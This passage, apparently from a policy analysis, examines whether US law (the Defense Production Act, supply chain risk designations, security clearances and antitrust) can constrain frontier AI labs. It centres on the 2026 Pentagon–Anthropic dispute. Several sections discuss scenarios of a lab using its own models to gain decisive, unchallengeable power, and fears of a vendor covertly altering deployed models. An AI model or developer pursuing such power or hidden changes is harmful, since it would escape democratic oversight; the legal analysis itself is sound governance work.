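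On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that if he refused, the government could use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology on those terms. Hegseth also called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out the next day that the two positions are hard to reconcile, because an order under the Act rests on the premise that the country's defence needs Claude. Anthropic was isolated, because other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

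Anthropic let the deadline pass without agreeing. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk rather than using the Act. That designation excludes a supplier from some or all government work.

### From priority access to retraining

Hegseth had not made clear which part of the Act he meant to use. Rozenshtein assumed it was Title I, because that title contains the power to compel, and argued that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands.

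The government could most easily defend a demand for priority access to the product Anthropic already sells. If computing capacity ran short, the government's requests would go ahead of everyone else's, but the Pentagon would get the same Claude as other customers. Agencies regularly use rated orders like this in defence procurement, including for software. But this power did not help Hegseth, because Anthropic was not refusing to sell Claude or making the Pentagon wait for it.

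Hegseth most likely wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, and both sides have a reasonable argument about this demand. The government could argue that removing a clause from a contract doesn't change the product, since Claude's weights and abilities stay the same. It could also rely on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't offer anyone an unrestricted Claude, so the Pentagon would be ordering a new product.

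The difference matters because a Commerce regulation lets a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Both exceptions would help Anthropic, but Commerce can override either one. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein's readers that neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government. That seems right as a reading of the words, but the government would be relying on a power that courts have rarely had to interpret since the 1950s.

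The most extreme demand would be for Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resisted the forbidden uses. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have read the Act as letting the government force companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have clearly said so if it had meant to give presidents that power. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. Rozenshtein counters with the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when officials claim a vast power from ambiguous words. He notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

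The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, holding that the government was asking for a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. Another in California ordered Apple to help, but the FBI found a different way into the phone before the court ruled on Apple's challenge. The government relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts fill procedural gaps. It would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that act to compel companies. But the act's priority power expressly excludes contracts of employment. The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude, but it could not use that power to stop the engineers who would do the work from resigning, a practical problem that the Apple cases also raised.

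Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem. If a company's choices about how to train a model are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment protects some choices companies make through algorithms, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The free speech argument is much weaker against an order for priority access, which leaves the model as Anthropic made it.

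### The steel seizure and compensation

If the Act did not cover a demand, the government could try to rely on the president's general authority over national defence. The Supreme Court largely ruled that out in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike and American troops fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman still had the requisition power in Title II of the Act, but his lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome for the emergency. He relied instead on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief.

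The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's order needed a basis in a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Truman gave the mills back, and the workers went on strike.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A rated order for priority access to Claude would be at the strong end of this scale. An order to hand over Claude's weights would probably be close to the weak end, because the Act once included a requisition power that Congress let lapse. The government's one alternative would be the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president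 take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote that power with factories and mines in mind, and no court has decided whether it could apply to an AI model.

Even if a seizure were lawful, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation for taking private property for public use. The Supreme Court has applied this rule to farmers' raisins and has held that trade secrets can be property too, so secret model weights would probably qualify. The question seldom arises with a rated order, because the government pays for what it buys. If officials took a copy of the weights, Anthropic would still have its own, and a court would have to value the lost secrecy of an asset behind a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The right to compensation would not let Anthropic refuse the seizure.

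*Youngstown* complicates the argument that AI companies already answer to elected government under existing law. The case is good evidence that the law can restrain a president, even in wartime. But the steel companies won because Truman had no statute authorizing the seizure, so a president's emergency power over a private company is roughly as wide as Congress has made it. If Congress has not provided for a danger from AI, the president usually can't fill the gap by declaring the danger serious.

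### Could the Act stop a company's work?

People who worry about decisive power may want the government to halt a training run rather than buy the resulting model. It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act, which was built to increase production, allows the government to order a halt.

The argument that it can starts with the Act's allocation power. A power to decide who may have a material includes a power to refuse it, and rationing in the Korean War limited what civilian manufacturers could make. Commerce's regulations describe a kind of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to keep exporters from sending masks and gloves abroad. On this reading, the president could order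 a lab to take its data centre off a training run and use it for defence work.

The counterargument is that all these orders stopped one use to supply another. Copper that didn't go into refrigerators could go into ammunition, and masks that stayed in the country could go to American hospitals. If the government left a lab's chips idle because the model they were training was too dangerous, it would gain no supplies. Commerce's regulations also reserve allocation mainly for shortages that rated orders can't resolve.

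The Act also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is "scarce and critical", and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on Title I generally, but the statute attaches it to these distribution controls, so it would not limit an ordinary rated order. It would matter for a ban on selling a model to the public. The model itself is hard to call scarce, because a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, although the computing power may be scarce.

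The government would therefore have a better chance in court with an order tied to a real defence need. Officials could use rated orders to take up much of a lab's computing capacity, which would slow its research as a side effect. An outright ban on building a dangerous model would be much harder to defend, especially if judges applied the major questions doctrine and asked where Congress had authorised the president to shut down part of an industry.

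### An Act that keeps running out

Congress has always given the Act an expiry date. The last long renewal ended on September 30, 2025, and most of the Act had no force for about six weeks. Congress revived it in November, but only until January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). In December the annual defence bill extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). Title I was therefore in force when Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, though it had not been the previous October.

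The next extension was even shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to December 11 as part of a bill to keep the government funded. The bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

After a lapse, existing contracts under the Act remain binding, and the Pentagon can still place some priority orders under other statutes. Four sections of the Act never expire. They restrict wage and price controls, protect companies from lawsuits for obeying orders, allow approved industry agreements, and provide for review of foreign investment. None of these sections would let the president order an American lab to supply a model.

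The day after Hegseth's ultimatum, Davidson, Beatty and colleagues (2026) introduced *H.R. 7688*, the DPA Modernization Act. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 and allow the use of Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would restrict presidents less than it sounds, because they can declare national emergencies themselves. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

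Warren Davidson, the bill's Republican sponsor, also tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in June. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would have limited controls on civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. If the government bought shares in a company with Title III money, the amendment would also have kept its stake below 15 per cent, a limit relevant to Trump's interest in owning parts of AI companies.

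The House chose a simpler renewal. It approved by voice vote an amendment from French Hill, the chairman of the committee that had backed the reforms (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*). The main change in the version Hill submitted was to replace "2026" with "2031" (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The House passed the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while Senate Democrats were still blocking their chamber's version (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). By December 3, Senate leaders were trying to combine a defence bill with another short-term funding bill before the deadline (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). They had not reached a deal, and the Modernization Act had not become law.

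These repeated deadlines weaken the argument that existing law already makes AI companies answer to elected government. If the government's main power to compel production can lapse because Congress is fighting over an unrelated budget, a company's duty to answer to the government depends partly on timing. Expiry dates do make Congress revisit a power it has otherwise handed to the president, and someone who cares about elected authority should welcome that. But Congress has moved the date three times in less than a year without settling whether Title I allows the president to make an AI company change its terms or retrain its model.

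### What an order would leave with the company

Suppose the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic under the Act to supply Claude without restrictions, and the company had obeyed. Anthropic would still have had the weights, the engineers and its own access to the model. The Act is therefore only a partial answer to the legitimacy objection. An order to supply a model strengthens the government, which might help it resist a company that tried to seize power. But the order does not restrict what the company does with its own copy, so a lab could fill every government order and still use the model internally to build up decisive power.

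To use Title I well, officials also need to know what a company has, because a rated order has to describe what the government wants and they can't describe a model they don't know exists. Title VII gives them a way to find out, but they still have to know which company to ask and what to ask.

The government could act quickly once it knew what it wanted. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and officials can write an order in less time than that. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expected Anthropic to comply with a formal order under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. Courts can sometimes suspend an order within days.

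The penalties for disobedience look small for companies this large. Someone who wilfully breaks a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Davidson proposed raising the fine to $100,000, which would still be trivial for a leading lab. The prison term is a more serious threat to an executive. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and further refusal would then be contempt.

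Baker suggests that officials may not need to issue an order, because the possibility of one can be enough to make a company agree. It wasn't enough in February, when Anthropic refused to change its terms under a threat of uncertain legality. In June, Anthropic obeyed a signed export order within hours, though the order's legal basis was also doubtful. Two episodes are thin evidence, and the June order asked Anthropic to withdraw a product for a time rather than give up a principle. Still, they suggest that a company may resist an official's threat and yet obey a formal order. Hegseth never tested this with the Defense Production Act. He had another way to punish Anthropic, through the Pentagon's power as a customer.

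## Can the government shut a company out of secrets and contracts?

The US government is the world's largest customer, and it decides who may see its secrets, so it can hurt a company by refusing to deal with it. A company that loses its security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, can no longer work on secret programmes. A supply chain risk designation can keep a supplier's products out of the government work that other contractors do. Hegseth made two such designations against Anthropic in March 2026, under separate statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco later ruled one unlawful, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

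### Clearances for people and for companies

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency or a company with classified work sponsors them. The applicant answers a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, carries out most background investigations. Officials then decide whether to grant access at the confidential, secret or top secret level, and keep checking the person afterwards. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

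A company needs a facility clearance before it can take on classified contracts. It must sign a security agreement, and its senior executive and security officer must hold clearances. It must watch for employees who might leak, report suspicious approaches, and admit inspectors who check how it protects classified material. It must also disclose its foreign owners, lenders and directors. If a foreign investor could influence the company, the government can demand anything from a board resolution to a proxy agreement, under which cleared Americans vote the investor's shares. These rules matter to AI companies because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have taken money from state-backed funds in the Gulf. However, a small stake seldom leads to the stricter measures.

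Courts rarely question the refusal of a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, because of his criminal convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him from a job that required one. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny the clearance. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that courts should be reluctant to intrude on such judgements unless Congress has told them to. The board could still check whether the Navy had followed its own procedures, and in another case that year the Court left room for employees to bring constitutional claims.

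The government's most famous use of this power was against J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, where he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the commission suspended his clearance, citing that advice and Communist associations that officials had known about for years. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one on June 29, 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

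Oppenheimer lost his influence in Washington but kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he could work on any physics that wasn't secret. He could not have gone on designing bombs there, because the government has long read the Atomic Energy Act as making nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment anyone creates them, even if the work is privately funded.

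### How much of an AI company is cleared?

No statute treats AI the way the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A training method a lab develops with its investors' money ordinarily meets none of these conditions. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government impose a secrecy order on a private patent application, but a lab can avoid this by not applying for a patent.

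AI companies do not routinely publish how many of their employees hold clearances, so outsiders have to infer the number. The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic and comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in the San Francisco case. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 national security customers have had their own models, called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

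That is a small sum for a company that measures the revenue at stake in the dispute in billions. A facility clearance also doesn't require most employees to hold personal clearances. Researchers who train the next commercial Claude don't need one unless they handle classified material, and most of the foreign researchers among them could not get one. A lab can therefore hold a Top Secret clearance while doing its most important work, developing new models, outside the clearance system. If the government withdrew the clearance, the lab would lose its classified contracts but could continue that research.

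### Hegseth's two designations

On February 27, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no business that dealt with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He wrote that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Here a cabinet secretary was making the legitimacy objection, but about a supplier's contract terms rather than a company with decisive power.

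Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, after the announcement, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. He relied on section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress wrote to protect sensitive military systems from foreign tampering, and on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both sections require him to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

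| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the supplier may do to the system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Warning to the supplier | None under the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, which officials may delay if the need is urgent |
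| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld, September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because of the rule about courts, and filed both on March 9. By then the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had begun to drop its products. More than 100 business customers had told the company they were worried about dealing with it, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

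In court the government retreated from most of Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's site, lists the Justice Department's assurances about section 3252. Military contractors could use Claude in their work for commercial customers and other federal agencies. They could also use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the work.

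### Why the San Francisco judge ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the two social media orders and the designation under section 3252 were unlawful, after temporarily blocking them in March. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

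The evidence didn't support this fear. Once Anthropic delivers a model to a Pentagon system, the company can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. The company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The government did not dispute any of this. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain a hidden change, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

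That left the claim that officials could not trust Anthropic in particular, and Lin concluded that they were really objecting to its public criticism. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. The punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found that it had denied Anthropic the warning and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

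Officials' conduct helped Anthropic's case. Lin, like Rozenshtein, noted that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act conflicted with the designation. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to press reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

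Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and both sides agreed that it could choose its own AI supplier. She also rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order exceeded the president's powers. The government had already appealed her March order, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that it was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

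The other case went worse for Anthropic from the start. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

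Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas held that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

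Katsas also dismissed the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving the company a fair chance to object. Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term he considered essential, not because it favoured more regulation of AI.

Much of the ruling depends on whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, quotes the key passages. Katsas defined "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a particular motive, so in his view what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson answered that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors"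 who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable.

### Can both rulings be right?

The two statutes differ enough for a court to reject one designation and uphold the other. The term "any person" fits an American company much more easily than "an adversary" does. Lin was also judging Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. But the courts made contradictory findings about Hegseth's motive. He made both designations on the same day, and Lin found that he acted to punish speech, while Katsas found that he acted over a contract term.

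Lin's account of the specific incidents is more convincing. One of Claude's refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation began with a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. These episodes might make a cautious buyer choose another product, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere with a military system.

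Henderson has the better argument about the meaning of section 4713, though not an overwhelming one. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and words at the end of a list usually take some of their meaning from the words before them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Software suppliers routinely limit what customers may do with their products, so a reading that treats such limits as a security risk covers a very large number of companies.

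The best argument for the government comes from the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a danger in war even if it means no harm, and that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Both points are reasonable, but they justify buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon could always do. They don't explain why the Pentagon also needed to keep Anthropic out of other companies' work, unless a contractor was putting Claude into something the military would depend on.

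The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The appeals court's September ruling covered both challenges, but it may not last. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

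### What a president could demand as a customer

The government could also use its buying power to make AI companies safer rather than to punish them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government must treat the security of the leading labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. They address their proposals to the president, who can change what agencies demand from suppliers much faster than Congress can pass a law.

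Hegseth used this kind of power in January, when he ordered "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts without a vote in Congress. A president could in the same way require guards on model weights, background checks for the staff who handle them, or inspections of a lab's data centres. The facility clearance system already imposes comparable duties on companies that hold classified material.

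Section 4713 might help enforce such terms. The statute covers the risk that any person, not just the supplier, may tamper with a product. If a lab guarded its models so badly that a foreign intelligence service could plant a hidden function in one before delivery, the Pentagon could exclude the lab without accusing it of anything worse than carelessness. This use would fit the law's purpose far better than the dispute over Anthropic's contract did, and it would not depend on Katsas's broad reading of "manipulate".

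But a contract binds only a company that signs it. *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, prevents a president from imposing the same terms by decree on a lab that has no government contract, unless a statute authorises it. A president could threaten to exclude labs that refuse, but the strength of that threat depends on how much exclusion would hurt them.

### A company that does not need the customer

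The Pentagon's threat to exclude Anthropic did not make it give up its two restrictions, even though the company expected to lose billions. That is one case, and Anthropic had reason to hope for relief in court, which Lin granted 17 days after it sued. Anthropic also considered the restrictions part of its reason for existing, whereas a company arguing about price or delivery dates would probably have given way.

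Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties would have been far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the Pentagon's business. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, also sells cloud services to the military. If Amazon had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic might have lost the computers it uses to train and run its models. Such an order could put pressure even on a lab that doesn't want government contracts, because every leading lab depends on companies that have them. But Lin found that no statute authorised the order, and the Justice Department did not defend anything so broad. The government can lawfully exclude a company only from selling to the government and from taking part in other firms' government work.

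Losing those sales might hardly matter to a lab close to decisive power, because it could still use its best model itself. Exclusion would also deprive the armed forces of that model, weakening the government relative to the company. Trump and Hegseth faced a mild form of this problem in February. They declared Anthropic a danger to national security but gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

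Pushing a company away can also leave the government knowing less about what the company is building. A supplier to the Pentagon hands over each new model for testing before use, but a company that isn't a supplier has no such duty, and the Pentagon's inspectors have no reason to visit it. Anthropic kept talking to the government anyway. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and Amodei discussed the model at the White House in April, while the D.C. case was still going on. Anthropic did this voluntarily, when it wanted its government business back.

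Working closely with a company does not guarantee that officials will understand its technology. The Pentagon had used Claude for about two years and vetted Anthropic for 18 months, yet Michael based his memorandum on a power over deployed models that the company did not have. Lin pointed out that Anthropic could easily have corrected him if anyone had asked before the designation. Amodei also warned the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which a military buyer should want to hear from a supplier. Other labs saw what happened after he repeated the warning in public, and they may be slower to tell officials about faults in their own models.

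## Can antitrust and corporate law limit who controls a company?

Antitrust and corporate law apply even to a lab that sells nothing to the government. Antitrust law limits what the lab may do to its competitors, and corporate law determines who runs it and whose interests they must serve. Officials have used both against very large companies. The Justice Department broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, and in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California got OpenAI to keep a nonprofit in charge of its business. But antitrust law allows a company to become dominant by building a better product, and corporate law mostly makes directors answer to shareholders rather than the public.

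### What antitrust law forbids and allows

American antitrust law has three main prohibitions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing between rivals. Section 2 bans monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors, and it also bans attempts to monopolise. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and states and private companies can sue too. Enforcement mostly comes after the fact, but companies must report large mergers and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them.

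Senator John Sherman defended the 1890 Sherman Act in terms close to the legitimacy objection, telling the Senate that a country unwilling to endure a king in politics should not endure one over the production and sale of necessities. Courts have read the Act more narrowly. The Federal Trade Commission explains that a company may lawfully have a monopoly and charge high prices, and breaks the law only if it tries to get or keep the monopoly "through unreasonable methods". The lawful causes of a monopoly that courts usually list are "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", as quoted in *The Morality of Monopolization Law*.

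Courts have a good reason for this leniency. If the law punished companies for winning, fewer would invest in trying to win, and customers would be worse off. But courts are assuming that the worst a dominant company can do is overcharge its customers or stop improving its product. In 2003 a federal appeals court compared section 2 to the guarantee of free elections in politics. Like that guarantee, antitrust law protects competition but doesn't act against whoever wins it fairly. That is tolerable while the winner has to compete again, as an elected politician does, but a company with decisive power could prevent any further competition.

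### Power won by research alone

Suppose a lab uses its own models to speed up its research, and after a year has a system that no army could resist. Section 7 of the Clayton Act doesn't apply because the lab has bought no competitor, and section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't apply because it has made no agreement with its rivals. Section 2 of the Sherman Act requires exclusionary conduct, and the courts protect a company's right to outdo its rivals at research.

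The government's case would be harder still if the lab kept the system for internal use, because a system that nobody outside the company can buy has no price and no market share. Monopoly power is power over a market, as Judge James Boasberg explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). A company has this power if it could maximise its profits by charging substantially more than a competitive price. Direct proof is rare, so courts usually infer monopoly power from a dominant share of a market that newcomers can't easily enter.

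A real lab, however, needs chips, electricity and data centres from other companies. If it signed exclusive contracts to keep chips away from its rivals, the antitrust agencies might have an ordinary case under section 2 of the Sherman Act. They could also sue to block it from buying its closest competitor. Antitrust law can therefore block some routes to decisive power, but it allows a lab to compete by paying more for chips and using them better.

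Officials also couldn't easily use antitrust law to make the lab share its model. Under the essential facilities doctrine, courts have sometimes required a company to give competitors access to something they can't reasonably duplicate. The Supreme Court cast doubt on that doctrine in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*.

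Antitrust law can even discourage caution, because a court might treat an agreement among the leading labs to slow their research as a restraint of trade. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* attributes the lack of cooperation on safety partly to labs' fear of antitrust suits. It suggests that the Defense Production Act's protection for approved agreements could cover a pact to pause or pace the growth of training runs. The memorandum places antitrust among the "somewhat less promising" powers for overseeing advanced AI.

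### From complaint to remedy

The government usually needs years to prove that a company broke antitrust law, and then it has to persuade a judge to order a remedy.

| Case | Filed | Decision on the claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | November 1974 | None; settled in January 1982 | Break-up on January 1, 1984 |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | Google liable, August 2024 | Limits on conduct, September 2025; appeals pending |
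| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | Google liable, April 2025 | Limits on conduct, September 2026 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | None; appeal pending |

AT&T is the best example of what antitrust law can do to a company that seems too large to control. It was the country's biggest private employer, with about a million workers. According to a later summary by the U.S. Department of Justice, the 1982 decree separated AT&T's local telephone monopoly from its long-distance and manufacturing businesses, which faced competition. AT&T obeyed, but it had agreed to the terms, and in return the settlement freed it from an older decree that had kept it out of the computer business.

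The government has not broken up any of today's technology companies. In its search case against Google, the Justice Department proved that the company had used exclusive contracts to make its search engine the default on billions of phones and computers. Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, he instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered the company to share some of its search data with competitors. The ban also covers Google's AI app, Gemini, so that Google can't use the same tactics to dominate chatbots.

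ChatGPT did not exist when the government filed that case. By the time Mehta chose a remedy, AI products had become a threat to Google's dominance, and DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) says this played a key part in his decision. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. Google is also appealing, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The dispute is over whether paying for default placement is competition on the merits. The parties jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

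In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema also found that Google had broken the law but declined to split the company. She instead barred Google from favouring its own advertising services over rivals' (Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complained that the remedies did not match the severity of the offences. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which had filed briefs supporting the government, but his description of the outcomes is fair. By Law360's count (*Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*), the two agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

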